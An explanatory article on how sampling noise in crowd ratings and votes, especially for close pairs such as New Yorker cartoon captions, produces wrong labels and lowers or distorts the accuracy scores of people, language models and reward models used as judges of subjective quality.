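# Crowd-averaged preference margins: how close comparisons affect accuracy scores for judges of subjective quality

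## What is a crowd-averaged preference margin?

A crowd-averaged preference margin is the difference between the average ratings that a group of people gave to two items of the same kind, such as two jokes or two recordings of the same voice. It measures how much more the group liked one item than the other. Researchers rely on it because questions of taste have no established right answers. To test a sense of humour, for example, they ask a crowd which of two captions is funnier, treat the crowd's favourite as the right answer, and count how often the test-taker picks it.

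The test-taker, or judge, may be a person, a language model (a program that reads and writes text) or a reward model (a program that rates a text's quality with a single number). A judge's result is a percentage, and every pair counts equally towards it, whether the crowd had a clear favourite or only a slight preference.

### From single ratings to an accuracy score

Suppose a magazine publishes a cartoon without a caption and two readers each send one in. A hundred people rate caption A and another hundred rate caption B, using the scale from the New Yorker's weekly caption contest: 1 for unfunny, 2 for somewhat funny, 3 for funny. Caption A receives 50 ones, 30 twos and 20 threes, an average of 1.70. Caption B receives 60 ones, 30 twos and 10 threes, an average of 1.50. Both would have done well in the real contest. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports an average rating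 of about 1.21 across 365 contests, and an average of about 1.82 for the ten best captions.

Averaging hides a lot of disagreement among raters. Half of them found caption A unfunny, but one in five gave it the top mark. The usual measure of this spread is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance between each rating and the mean. It is 0.78 for A and 0.67 for B. Because the standard deviation describes how much people's ratings differ, adding more raters does not make it shrink.

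The standard error describes the average. Another hundred readers would have produced a slightly different figure from 1.70, and the standard error is the typical size of that wobble:

standard error = standard deviation / √(number of ratings)

The standard error is 0.78 / 10, or 0.078, for A and 0.067 for B. Because it shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, halving it takes four times as many raters. The New Yorker's rating system shows promising captions to more people, and Zhang and colleagues count an average of 821 ratings for the top 5% of captions and about 85 for the bottom half. If ratings in both groups had the same standard deviation as caption A's, the standard errors would be 0.027 and 0.085.

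The margin is the difference between the two averages, 1.70 − 1.50 = 0.20 points in favour of A. Its standard error combines those of the two averages. If different people rated the two captions independently, it is √(0.078² + 0.067²), or about 0.10. The 0.20 is an estimate of the true margin, the difference we would get if the whole population of possible raters had rated both captions.

The test's builder creates the answer key by keeping the margin's sign and discarding its size. The margin favours A, so A becomes the label, the item scored as correct. A margin of 0.02 would have produced the same label, but with a greater chance of error. Pairs with small margins are called close pairs, and those with large margins are called wide pairs. There is no natural boundary between them, and each team of researchers picks its own cut-off.

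A test repeats this for many pairs and then gives the judge the same pairs. Here is a very short test, with captions A and B as the first pair.

| Pair | First caption's average | Second caption's average | Size of margin | Label | Judge's choice | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.50 | 0.20 | first | first | yes |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.82 | 0.61 | second | second | yes |
| 3 | 1.34 | 1.31 | 0.03 | first | second | no |
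| 4 | 1.15 | 1.48 | 0.33 | second | second | yes |

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge's choice matches the label, in this case three out of four, or 75%. A reward model scores each text separately and can give both the same score, so its accuracy also requires a rule for ties. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half a match.

A guess also earns half a point on average. A judge that flips a coin picks the labelled item with probability one half, so its average score is 50%, though on a short test of 100 pairs it will score anywhere between 40% and 60% about 96 times in 100. The chance level depends on the number of options. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test for reward models, offers one good answer among four for most of its questions, which lowers the average score for guessing on those questions to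 25%.

A judge with a fixed habit, such as always choosing the first item, will also score 50%, but only if the favourite comes first in half of the pairs. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot set of 250 pairs of designs and texts in which the experts' favourite came first 95.6% of the time, so always answering "first" scored 95.6%. Benchmark builders can avoid this problem by randomly assigning the order of the items in each pair.

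### Rating one item or choosing between two

In the example, each person answered a question about only one caption, and the two captions were compared afterwards by arithmetic. The alternative is to show people both captions and ask which is better. *NEXT data*, a public repository of responses from the New Yorker contest, contains both kinds of question: "How funny is this caption?" and "Which caption is funnier?"

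A direct comparison also gives a margin. Suppose a hundred people see A and B side by side and 60 choose A. A's vote share is 60%, which is 10 points above an even split. The sign of this margin gives the label, and its size shows how close the pair is. The vote share is an average of ones for people who chose A and zeros for people who did not, so the same formula gives its standard error, which is about 5 percentage points here.

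The main reason to rate items singly is that it takes fewer judgments than comparing them in pairs. A typical New Yorker contest has about 6,000 captions, which could form about 18 million pairs, while single ratings require only one average per caption. *Spectral Methods for Ranking with Scarce Data* (Varma, Jain and Gilbert, 2020) describes two contests in which readers rated a selection of 29 captions singly and also compared them in pairs. Each caption received roughly 200 ratings, or about 5,800 in all, and each of the 406 possible pairs received roughly 300 votes, or about 120,000 in all.

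The votes give finer resolution than the ratings. If one of caption A's ratings and one of caption B's are drawn at random, A's is higher in 36% of cases, B's is higher in 23%, and the two are equal in 41%. A three-point scale cannot show which caption the raters behind those equal ratings would have chosen. Brocai and Becker (2026) ran into this limit in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, which used one dataset of each kind to study language models as judges. In the first, teachers compared two school texts at a time and picked the one that students would find easier. In the second, raters scored student essays individually from 1 to 6. Brocai and Becker treat the essay scores as the noisier guide to quality, since two essays with the same score may be equally good or may differ by less than the scale can register.

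Direct choice also removes some of the effect of mood. A person who feels generous will look kindly on both captions, so the generosity largely cancels when they choose between them. When different people rate the two captions, their moods affect the averages. But a forced choice does not record how good either caption was, so a 60% vote share could come from two excellent jokes or two feeble ones.

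### How a difference in quality becomes a probability

A margin of 0.20 rating points and a vote share of 60% are in different units, so comparing them requires a theory of how people choose. Two very similar theories are the most widely used.

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the fact that people who compare the same two things repeatedly do not always give the same answer. He supposed that each look at an item produces a slightly different impression of its quality, and that these impressions scatter around a typical value in a bell curve. The observer chooses A whenever their impression of A is higher than their impression of B on that occasion. The answer changes more often when the typical values are closer together, so we can infer the distance between them from the share of "A is better" answers.

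In Thurstone's simplest version, which he called Case V, the impressions of every item scatter equally widely and independently of one another. The difference between two impressions then scatters √2 times as widely as either, and the formula is

distance between A and B = 1.414 × z

where z is the point on a standard bell curve below which the observed share falls. For a 60% share z is 0.253, and the distance is 0.36, in units of the scatter of a single item.

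Thurstone's reasoning was about a single observer. He thought it would also apply to a group in which each person judges once, but he was less sure of this for handwriting or school compositions than for the heaviness of weights. He wrote that the assumption was safe unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". An example would be an audience in which half the people love puns and the other half cannot stand them.

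The version in commonest use today carries the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked it out for chess in the 1920s, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, recount. Each item has a positive strength, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is A's share of the two strengths together:

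P(A over B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

If a and b are the natural logarithms of the strengths, the same formula reads

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

and only the difference a − b matters. When it is zero the probability is 50%. A difference of 0.2 gives 55%, close to a coin flip, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The formula also runs backwards: a 60% vote share corresponds to a difference of 0.41. Thurstone's model has the same structure with a bell curve in place of this S-shaped one, and Hamilton and colleagues note that in practice the two usually give very similar results.

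The model also places all the items on one scale, so it can estimate margins for pairs that no one compared. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, works through a taste test of four versions of a product. Of the 140 people who compared the first two versions, 112 (80%) preferred the second. No one compared the third with the fourth. Fitting the model to all the votes gives the four versions strengths of 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. These strengths imply that the second should beat the first 83% of the time and the third should beat the fourth 62% of the time. A statistical check gave no reason to doubt the fit. Bradley reports that the model usually fits data from food and consumer tests well. Where it fails, he often found that some item had a characteristic the others lacked, which swayed people's choices whenever that item was in the pair, a problem similar to the one that worried Thurstone.

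Varma and colleagues tested whether average ratings can stand in for strengths, using one of their two New Yorker contests. They put each caption's average rating into the formula in place of a and b, computed the predicted vote share for every pair, and plotted the predictions against the real votes. By this method, the 0.20-point margin between captions A and B would correspond to a 55% vote. The predictions followed the votes fairly well, which mildly surprised the researchers, who concluded that the averages determine the Bradley–Terry strengths up to a change of scale. The evidence is a scatter plot for 29 captions under one cartoon. It supports treating rating margins and vote shares as measures of the same underlying difference, but not assuming a fixed conversion between them for every crowd and every scale.

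### Who uses such scores

Developers train reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula. In the standard method, as Malik and colleagues explain, they take pairs of answers to the same request, one "chosen" and one "rejected", and train the model so that the difference between its two scores predicts which answer was chosen. They then use the reward model to steer the training of a language model, or to select the best of several drafts. The natural test of a reward model is its accuracy on new pairs. *DualEval* (2026), for instance, reports accuracies of 73.9% for a proprietary reward model and 57.3% for a public one on 195 pairs of answers to coding requests, each with a clear human winner. *RMGAP* (2026) applies the same measure to 24 reward-model configurations and adds a stricter one, in which the model must rank the preferred answer above all three rivals.

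A second group of users wants automatic evaluators, language models that stand in for human readers when there is too much text for people to assess. The human data for this often consist of single ratings. *CLIN* (2026) tested three language models as critics of short Persian literary texts by converting people's ratings into pairwise preferences and checking how closely the models' choices followed them. It reported correlations instead of accuracy, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For creativity, the three models' correlations were between 0.13 and 0.19.

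Other tests measure taste for its own sake. Humour researchers have done this with pairs of cartoon captions for a decade, and *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) describes the method as widely used. Wu and colleagues apply it to posters, brand designs, book covers and technical diagrams, using the majority choice of three experts, rather than a crowd, as the label. Three voters either split two to one or all agree, so the margin in their test can take only two sizes.

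## How often does a crowd average put the wrong option ahead?

The label of a pair depends partly on who happened to rate it. Even if the population finds caption A funnier, a particular hundred raters may give caption B the higher average, and B then becomes the right answer in the test. How often this happens depends on the true margin and the standard error of the difference between the two averages.

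### The label error rate at a given true margin

Suppose the population prefers A by a true margin of δ (delta), and the raters are a random sample of that population. Different samples would produce different observed margins. If each average rests on a few dozen ratings or more, these margins form something close to a bell curve centred on δ, and the spread of the curve is the standard error of the difference, s. The label is right whenever the observed margin is above zero. Zero lies δ/s standard errors below the centre of the curve, so

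P(label is right) = Φ(δ / s)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The label error rate is the remainder, 1 − Φ(δ / s). When each item has n ratings with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error is s = σ√(2/n).

For captions like A and B, whose ratings had standard deviations of 0.78 and 0.67, a σ of 0.7 is reasonable. With 100 ratings per item, s is 0.7 × √0.02, or 0.099. A true margin of 0.05 is then 0.505 standard errors. Since Φ(0.505) is 0.693, the label is wrong 30.7% of the time. The same calculation gives the label error rate for other margins and other numbers of ratings:

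| True margin | 25 ratings per item | 100 ratings per item | 1,000 ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 46.0% | 42.0% | 26.1% |
| 0.05 | 40.0% | 30.7% | 5.5% |
| 0.10 | 30.7% | 15.6% | 0.07% |
| 0.20 | 15.6% | 2.2% | under 0.001% |
| 0.30 | 6.5% | 0.12% | under 0.001% |

Some figures appear twice because halving the margin has the same effect as dividing the number of ratings by four. Very close pairs therefore need many more ratings. Reducing the label error rate to 5% takes about 30 ratings per item when the true margin is 0.30, about 265 when it is 0.10, about 1,060 when it is 0.05 and about 6,600 when it is 0.02.

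Margins that small are common at the top of the New Yorker contest. *newyorker oogiri caption*, a public dataset of captions and their average ratings, begins with contests 514, 518 and 519. The two highest-rated captions in those contests are 0.007, 0.043 and 0.040 points apart, respectively. If the true margin in contest 514 were 0.007, averaging 1,000 ratings of each caption would still put the two in the wrong order 41% of the time. Reducing that error rate to 5% would take more than 50,000 ratings of each.

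The table is simplified in two ways. One is that it in effect counts half of all ties as errors. With 100 ratings per item, the averages move in steps of 0.01, so at a true margin of 0.05 they are exactly equal about 3.5% of the time.

The other is the single value of σ. Many captions in the contest get almost only the lowest mark, and *A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm for Large-Scale Crowdsourcing* (Mankoff, Nowak and Tánczos, 2017) points out that the ratings of such captions vary very little. On a three-point scale, the ratings of a caption with the contest's overall average of 1.21 must have a standard deviation between 0.41 and 0.61. With a σ of 0.5 and 100 ratings per item, the label error rate at a true margin of 0.05 is 24% instead of 31%. An evaluator who has the individual ratings should therefore calculate σ for each item.

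### How far to trust a label, given the observed margin

In practice nobody knows the true margin, and observed margins tend to overstate it. If a pair has an observed margin of 0.10, its label is therefore less likely to be right than the 84% that the formula above gives for a true margin of 0.10.

An observed margin of 0.10 could be a true margin of 0.05 overestimated by 0.05, or a true margin of 0.15 underestimated by 0.05. The two errors are equally likely, but in most collections of pairs small true margins are more common than large ones. So the true margin is more often 0.05 than 0.15.

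To put a number on this, suppose the true margins in a collection of pairs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of τ (tau). The curve is centred on zero, because which item of a pair comes first is arbitrary. Each observed margin d is a true margin plus an independent error with standard deviation s. By the standard result for adding two normal quantities, the true margins of all the pairs with the same observed margin d form another bell curve, with

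mean = w × d and standard deviation = s × √w, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The weight w is the share of the variance in observed margins that comes from real differences between items. It is always below 1, so the expected true margin is always smaller than the observed one. The label is right when the true margin has the same sign as d. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives

P(label is right, given d) = Φ(√w × |d| / s)

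The next table applies this to pairs with 100 ratings per item and a σ of 0.7. The second column shows how often the crowd average would put the wrong option ahead if the observed margin were the true one.

| Observed margin | Treated as the true margin | True margins widely spread (τ = 0.30) | True margins mostly small (τ = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 69.3% | 68.4% | 64.0% |
| 0.10 | 84.4% | 83.1% | 76.4% |
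| 0.20 | 97.8% | 97.2% | 92.4% |
| 0.30 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.4% |

The correction hardly matters when τ is 0.30, because w is 0.90. When τ is 0.10, w is about one half, so a pair with an observed margin of 0.10 has an expected true margin of only 0.05, and its label is wrong nearly a quarter of the time.

The evaluator can estimate τ from the data, because the variance of the observed margins is τ² + s². If the observed margins have a standard deviation of 0.14 and s is 0.099, then τ² is 0.0196 − 0.0098 = 0.0098, and τ is about 0.10. Under the model, the label error rate across a set of randomly chosen pairs is arctan(s/τ)/π, with the angle in radians. This is 25% when τ is 0.10 and 10% when τ is 0.30.

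The estimate of τ applies only to pairs chosen in the same way from similar items. Pairs from the top of a ranking have smaller true margins than random pairs. The spread also changes from one cartoon to the next. *Finding All ε-Good Arms in Stochastic Bandits* (2020) reports that 8 captions had ratings within 20% of the funniest one in one week's contest, and 187 did the following week. Caption averages also aren't really bell-shaped, since most are near the bottom of the scale and a few are much higher. The formula is a reasonable guide to the size of the correction, but a careful evaluator would fit the actual distribution of averages for each contest.

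### When some items get far more ratings than others

Both tables assume equal numbers of ratings. Captions in the New Yorker contest usually get very unequal numbers, because the organisers use adaptive sampling, in which the ratings so far determine which captions readers see next. They do this to find the funniest caption without showing readers thousands of bad ones.

Mankoff and colleagues describe one such algorithm. It first collects one rating for every caption and uses these to calculate a range of plausible values for each caption's true average. It then requests another rating for the current leader and one for whichever other caption's range has the highest top, and recalculates the ranges. It repeats this until the bottom of the leader's range is above the top of every other caption's. In two simulations with 1,000 items, the bottom half of the items received only about 15% and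 25% of the ratings.

In the real contest, leading captions collect 1,000 to 5,000 ratings while unlikely ones get fewer than 100, according to a presentation by Zhang and colleagues. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult tests for language models, gives a similar range, from a few dozen to a few thousand. Some researchers drop captions with few ratings. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) starts with 18,750 captions, with a median of 123 ratings, and for one of its labels keeps the 11,010 that have at least 100. With a σ of 0.7, that minimum limits the standard error of each average to 0.07. If two captions have 100 ratings each and a true margin of 0.05, the crowd average would still put the wrong one ahead 31% of the time.

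For unequal counts, the standard error of the difference is

s = √(σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂)

and the item with fewer ratings dominates it. Take a leading caption with 2,000 ratings and an also-ran with 80, both with a σ of 0.7. The leader contributes 0.00025 to the sum under the root and the also-ran contributes 0.0061, so s is 0.080. The pair is about as reliable as one with 154 ratings on each side. However many more ratings the leader collects, the pair can never do better than the equivalent of 160 on each side.

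The same margin cut-off therefore allows different error rates at different points in a ranking. At a true margin of 0.05, the label error rate is 1.2% for two captions with 2,000 ratings each, 26.5% for a caption with 2,000 against one with 80, and 32.6% for two captions with 80 each. Ratings of unfunny captions vary less, which offsets part of this difference. With a σ of 0.5, the error rate for two captions with 80 ratings each falls to 26.4%.

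Any item at the top of a ranking probably owes some of its position to sampling luck, even when all items have equally many ratings. If 100 captions were equally funny and each had 100 ratings, the top caption's score would on average be about 2.5 standard errors, or 0.18 points, too high, because its raters happened to be generous.

Adaptive sampling reduces this error for the leading captions, which keep getting ratings, but it leaves a different error in the captions it drops. Suppose two equally funny captions get 80 ratings each, after which the algorithm drops the one that is behind and takes the other to 2,000. At that point, before the extra ratings, the leader's average is typically 0.044 too high and the other's is 0.044 too low. The leader's next 1,920 ratings reduce its error to about 0.002, but the dropped caption gets no more ratings, so its error remains. On average, the final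 margin is 0.046 in favour of the leader, although the true margin is zero. Real algorithms are less abrupt, but they also tend to stop collecting ratings for captions that start badly. This is why *NEXT data* describes its randomly collected ratings as unbiased and its adaptively collected ones as biased.

The top of a ranking can be unsettled, as it was in contest 559, where the organisers ran two adaptive algorithms side by side on about 5,000 captions. Each algorithm collected about 250,000 ratings. NEXT's *How well do different adaptive algorithms perform?* shows that the two sets of ratings had different captions in first place, one with an average of 1.77 and the other with 1.83.

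Ratings without these distortions must come from a contest with random sampling. NEXT's *Crowdsourcing interface*, a guide from the maintainers of the data, lists contests 497–519 and 559 as having both adaptive and non-adaptive sampling, contest 540 as having only non-adaptive sampling, and all others as having only adaptive sampling. The list may be incomplete, because *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (2019) describes contest 641 as uniformly random, with about 155 ratings for each of 9,061 captions. The number of ratings per caption is a better indicator than the list, because the counts are nearly equal under uniform sampling and very unequal under adaptive sampling.

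### Error in the average and differences in taste

Researchers use "noise" for both the error in the average, which shrinks as more people vote, and the differences in taste that produce the standard deviation, which remain however many people vote.

If 60% of the population would choose caption A over caption B, a vote by a million people will almost certainly put A ahead, but about 400,000 of them will have voted for B. Those votes are not mistakes, so a person with ordinary taste can disagree with a correct label. A population split into camps with opposite tastes is an extreme case.

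The standard deviation also partly reflects individual inconsistency, since a person may rate the same joke differently on different days. Averaging removes the effect of this inconsistency on the label, along with the effect of who happened to take part. Separating inconsistency from differences in taste requires having the same people rate the same jokes twice. That is hard with the contest data, because *NEXT data* assigns a new participant number each time someone opens the page.

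More ratings cannot correct for an unrepresentative crowd either. They bring the average closer to the opinion of the kind of people who visit the rating page, who may not share the tastes of the magazine's other readers. The formulas above treat the raters as a random sample of the relevant population, so they give the label error rate only relative to the opinion of the kind of people who visit the page.

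### Seven voters per caption pair

In *Humor in Collective Discourse* (2015), Radev, Stent and colleagues collected many direct votes that show how often a small crowd reaches a clear verdict. For 50 New Yorker cartoons, they selected captions by more than a dozen automatic methods, such as picking the most negative caption or the one most similar to the rest. They added the magazine's three official finalists and some deliberately unfunny "antijokes". For each pair of captions, seven workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, chose the funnier one or answered that both or neither were funny.

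One caption led by at least four votes in 5,594 of the 15,154 pairs (36.9%), and by at least three votes in 8,131 pairs (53.6%). If seven people each chose between the captions by flipping a coin, one caption would lead by four or more votes, meaning 6–1 or 7–0, 12.5% of the time. Leads that large were about three times as common as chance would produce, so the workers evidently shared some preferences, although nearly two-thirds of the pairs had no such lead.

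The three-vote figure is harder to interpret. Seven coin flips produce a lead of at least three 45% of the time, so 53.6% is not far above chance. But if 30% of answers were "both" or "neither" and the rest were random, the chance rate would be only 26%. The chance rate for a four-vote lead would hardly change, at 11%, so the four-vote result is stronger evidence of shared preferences.

Seven votes are also too few to settle a close pair. If 60% of the population prefers one caption and everyone has to choose, a majority of seven voters will favour the other caption 29% of the time. One caption will lead by at least four votes in 18% of such pairs, and about one in nine of those leads will favour the less popular caption. Some of the 5,594 clear verdicts must therefore be due to chance, and some pairs with narrow verdicts must have had a clear favourite in the population. The pairs were also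 not a random sample of the contest, so 36.9% does not estimate how often two arbitrary captions differ clearly in funniness.

### Ratings and direct choices in contests 508 and 509

Another check is to ask a crowd both to rate the same captions and to choose the funnier of two, then compare the resulting rankings. The organisers did this in contests 508 and 509. According to NEXT, readers rated captions singly for the first part of the week, as usual. For the second half, the organisers kept only the leading captions and asked readers to do both tasks. NEXT puts the number of captions at 25, while Varma and colleagues, who analysed the data, counted 29 in each contest.

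The scatter plot by Varma and colleagues from contest 508, described in the previous section, shows that ratings and votes rise together. It does not give the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order, the figure an evaluator would want.

That share would fall short of 100% even if ratings and votes measured exactly the same thing. For a pair with a true margin of 0.05 rating points and a true vote share of 52%, ratings and votes would each put the captions in the right order 76% of the time, assuming a σ of 0.7 and roughly these contests' totals of 200 ratings per caption and 300 votes per pair. If their errors are independent, the two methods would agree only 63% of the time. For a pair with a true margin of 0.20 and a true vote share of 58%, they would agree more than 99% of the time. The organisers chose captions from the top of the ranking, where margins are small, so a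 fair amount of disagreement over their order would not be evidence against either method.

Some evidence from other tasks suggests that asking people to rate items is not interchangeable with asking them to compare items directly. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) used questions with known answers and found that a single rating was often considerably noisier than a single direct comparison. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), from the same line of work, describes seven Mechanical Turk experiments with 10 to 25 items each, in which workers either rated items or compared them. The researchers converted the ratings into comparisons, counted each tie as half an error, and checked both sets of answers against the known ones. If people compared two items by silently rating each and subtracting, direct comparisons should not have been more accurate than converted ratings.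 In some cases they were, and the paper's explanation is that people do not compare in this way. If that also holds for jokes, ratings and votes could favour different captions in some close pairs even with unlimited raters.

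## How do close pairs distort an accuracy score?

Close pairs lower a judge's accuracy score because their labels are more often wrong, and because the better item is harder to recognise even when the label is right. The overall score combines these two effects, but simple arithmetic can separate them.

### What label errors do to a score

Let a be the judge's true accuracy, meaning the share of pairs in which it picks the item that the whole population would rate higher. Let e be the label error rate. With only two options, the judge's choice matches the label when both are right and also when both are wrong. If the judge's errors are independent of the label's, the observed accuracy A is

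A = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Subtracting one half from each side and rearranging gives

A − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(a − 1/2)

Label errors multiply a judge's lead over guessing, which scores 50%, by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of labels that are wrong. If 30% of labels are wrong, the factor is 0.4, so a judge with a true accuracy of 90% scores 66%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 62%. The 10-point gap between the judges shrinks to 4 points. A perfect judge scores 1 − e, or 70%, which is the noise ceiling.

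*Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies a more general version of the formula to language models that mark other models' answers as right or wrong. This version has two error rates, because the marking model may pass bad answers more often than it fails good ones. In a pair test with randomly ordered items, the two rates are equal and the general version reduces to the formula above.

Sometimes the effect is small. *TamilEOT* (2026) presents a dataset for detecting when a speaker on the telephone has finished a turn. It estimates, from 197 clips checked by one listener, that 97.1% of the labels were right, and warns that a model scoring much above that would be agreeing with the labellers' errors. The best model in the paper scored 86.1%. The formula gives it a true accuracy of 88.4%, so wrong labels lowered its score by about two points.

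*HaluEval*, which tests whether an answer is supported by the evidence supplied with it, is a worse case. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the judges JEV and GPT-6 scored 87.5% and 86.7% on 240 of its answers. Both judges disagreed with the label on 26 answers, and human reviewers sided with the judges on 24 of them. With at least 24 wrong labels, a perfect judge could have scored no more than 90%. After the reviewers' corrections, JEV scored 95.8% and GPT-6 scored 98.3%, so JEV's lead of 0.8 points became a GPT-6 lead of 2.5 points. The corrected scores are rough because the reviewers belonged to the research team and did not check a random sample of labels.

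An evaluator who knows e can run the formula backwards:

a = 1/2 + (A − 1/2) / (1 − 2e)

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a correction of this kind for automated judges that researchers calibrate against imperfect human labels. The corrected accuracy is very sensitive to e when many labels are wrong. A score of 66% implies a true accuracy of 90% if e is 0.30, but only 82% if e is 0.25. If e is 0.35, the implied accuracy is an impossible 103%, so either e is too high or chance raised the score. The correction also magnifies the sampling error in A, by a factor of 2.5 when e is 0.30.

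### When the judge and the label err together

The formula assumes that the judge is no more likely to err on mislabelled pairs than on others. Across a whole test set this is usually false, because close pairs are hard to judge and prone to bad labels. Suppose half of the pairs are wide, with a true accuracy of 90% and no label errors, and half are close, with a true accuracy of 60% and a label error rate of 30%. The judge scores 90% on the wide pairs and 54% on the close ones, which averages 72%. Putting the overall averages into the formula (a = 75%, e = 15%) gives only 67.5%. It is safer to apply the formula separately to each range of margins.

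Even within a narrow range, the assumption fails if the judge has learned from the same ratings that produced the labels. If an unusual sample of raters put caption B ahead, a model trained on those ratings may also rank B first, and the test will count the shared mistake as a success. Such a judge can score above the noise ceiling. Any other bias the judge shares with the raters has a similar effect. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a way to validate language-model judges when each annotator labels only a few items, calls shared bias a limitation of every test that relies on human annotations.

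### How many pairs it takes to separate two judges

Shrinking the gap between two judges makes it much harder to detect. If each judge gets its own random sample of pairs, the usual formula for comparing two percentages gives

pairs per judge = 7.85 × [A₁(1 − A₁) + A₂(1 − A₂)] / (A₁ − A₂)²

With perfect labels, detecting the difference between a judge with 90% accuracy and one with 80% requires testing each on 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 196 pairs. The factor of 7.85 is for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. With 30% of labels wrong, the judges' scores are 66% and 62%, and each must be tested on 7.85 × 0.46 / 0.0016, or about 2,250 pairs. The smaller gap between the scores multiplies the number of pairs by 6.25. The rest of the increase arises because scores near 50% vary more from sample to sample.

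Scoring both judges on the same pairs reduces the number. The gap then depends only on split pairs, those in which exactly one judge matches the label, and the formula becomes

number of pairs = 7.85 × (share of split pairs − gap²) / gap²

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) calculates how often only one of two judges matches the label when their errors are independent. With the figures above, only the better judge matches in 15% of pairs, and only the worse judge does in 11%. These split pairs make up 26% of the total and the gap between the judges is 4 points, so the test needs about 1,270 pairs, with both judges scored on the same pairs.

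Real judges tend to fail on the same pairs, which further reduces the number of pairs needed. Suppose only the better judge is truly right on 13% of pairs, and only the worse judge on 3%. Their true accuracies can still be 90% and 80%, but they now disagree on only 16% of pairs, so about 780 pairs are enough even with the same label errors.

### The margin mix

A score can also fall when every label is right, because the test has more close pairs. A judge that is right on 90% of wide pairs and 60% of close ones scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% on a test with 80% wide pairs. On a test with 20% wide pairs, the same judge scores 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%.

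Label errors add to this distortion. If 30% of the labels on close pairs are wrong, the judge's score on them falls from 60% to 54%. This lowers the total score by 1.2 points to 82.8% on the first mix, and by 4.8 points to 61.2% on the second.

The 66% in this example is also the score of the judge with a true accuracy of 90% on pairs with a label error rate of 30%. A judge that has trouble with close pairs can therefore get the same score as one that rarely errs. To compare scores from two tests, readers need to know the margin mix and the number of ratings behind the labels in each.

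### More ratings per item or more pairs?

An evaluator who can collect 1,500 direct votes could take one vote on each of 1,500 pairs, or take three votes on each of 500 pairs and label each pair by majority. The second design gives fewer but more reliable labels. Dorner and Hardt proved that, with enough votes, the single-vote design is more likely to put the better of two judges ahead. They conjecture that the same is true when votes are few, and a numerical search over nearly five billion combinations of settings found no exception.

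For a fixed budget of votes, single votes distinguish two judges better than three votes each on a third as many pairs, even for near-ties, where a single vote is barely better than a coin flip. Let q be the chance that one voter picks the population's favourite. Scoring against a single vote multiplies the gap between two judges' accuracy scores by 2q − 1, and scoring against a majority of three multiplies it by a number that is 1 + 2q(1 − q) times larger. To make up for having a third as many pairs, three votes would have to enlarge the gap by more than √3, or 1.73, relative to single votes, but they enlarge it by at most 1.5, when q is close to one half. The loss from using three votes is smaller for near-ties than for clearer pairs. The budget is worth about 75% of what it would be with single votes for the closest pairs, and only 46% when q is 0.9.

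When labels are based on average ratings, the advantage of more pairs disappears as the margin approaches zero. Label errors do not change how often two judges disagree, so a pair with a label error rate of e is worth about (1 − 2e)² of a correctly labelled pair when comparing judges on the same pairs. When the margin is very small, (1 − 2e)² grows in proportion to the number of ratings per item, so doubling the ratings per item makes up for halving the number of pairs. The next table shows three ways to divide 20,000 ratings, assuming that each item appears in one pair and that ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7. The last two columns show how many correctly labelled pairs each design is worth.

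| Ratings per item | Number of pairs | Worth at a true margin of 0.05 | Worth at a true margin of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | 16 | 189 |
| 100 | 100 | 15 | 92 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

At a margin of 0.05, collecting 25 or 100 ratings per item makes little difference. At a margin of 0.20, 25 ratings per item is about twice as good as 100. None of the designs gets much information from the closer pairs.

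Dorner and Hardt limit their advice to ranking judges, as opposed to measuring how good each one is. On pairs that divide voters 60 to 40, for example, a judge with a true accuracy of 90% scores only 58% against single-vote labels. They also assume that new pairs cost almost nothing apart from the votes. That is true of New Yorker captions, which arrive by the thousand, but not of recordings that someone has to produce.

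For a test to rank two judges correctly, its labels must also be at least as reliable on the pairs that only the better judge gets right as on the pairs that only the worse judge gets right. If the better judge's lead comes from close pairs, where labels are least reliable, a test with one vote per pair may rank the worse judge higher, however many pairs it has. More votes per pair can then correct the ranking.

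Experiments with other kinds of human ratings are mostly consistent with this. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. But Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than fewer ratings on more items. They mainly used measures such as the average distance between a model's ratings and the crowd's, which depend on the exact value of the crowd's average and not just on which side of a threshold it falls.

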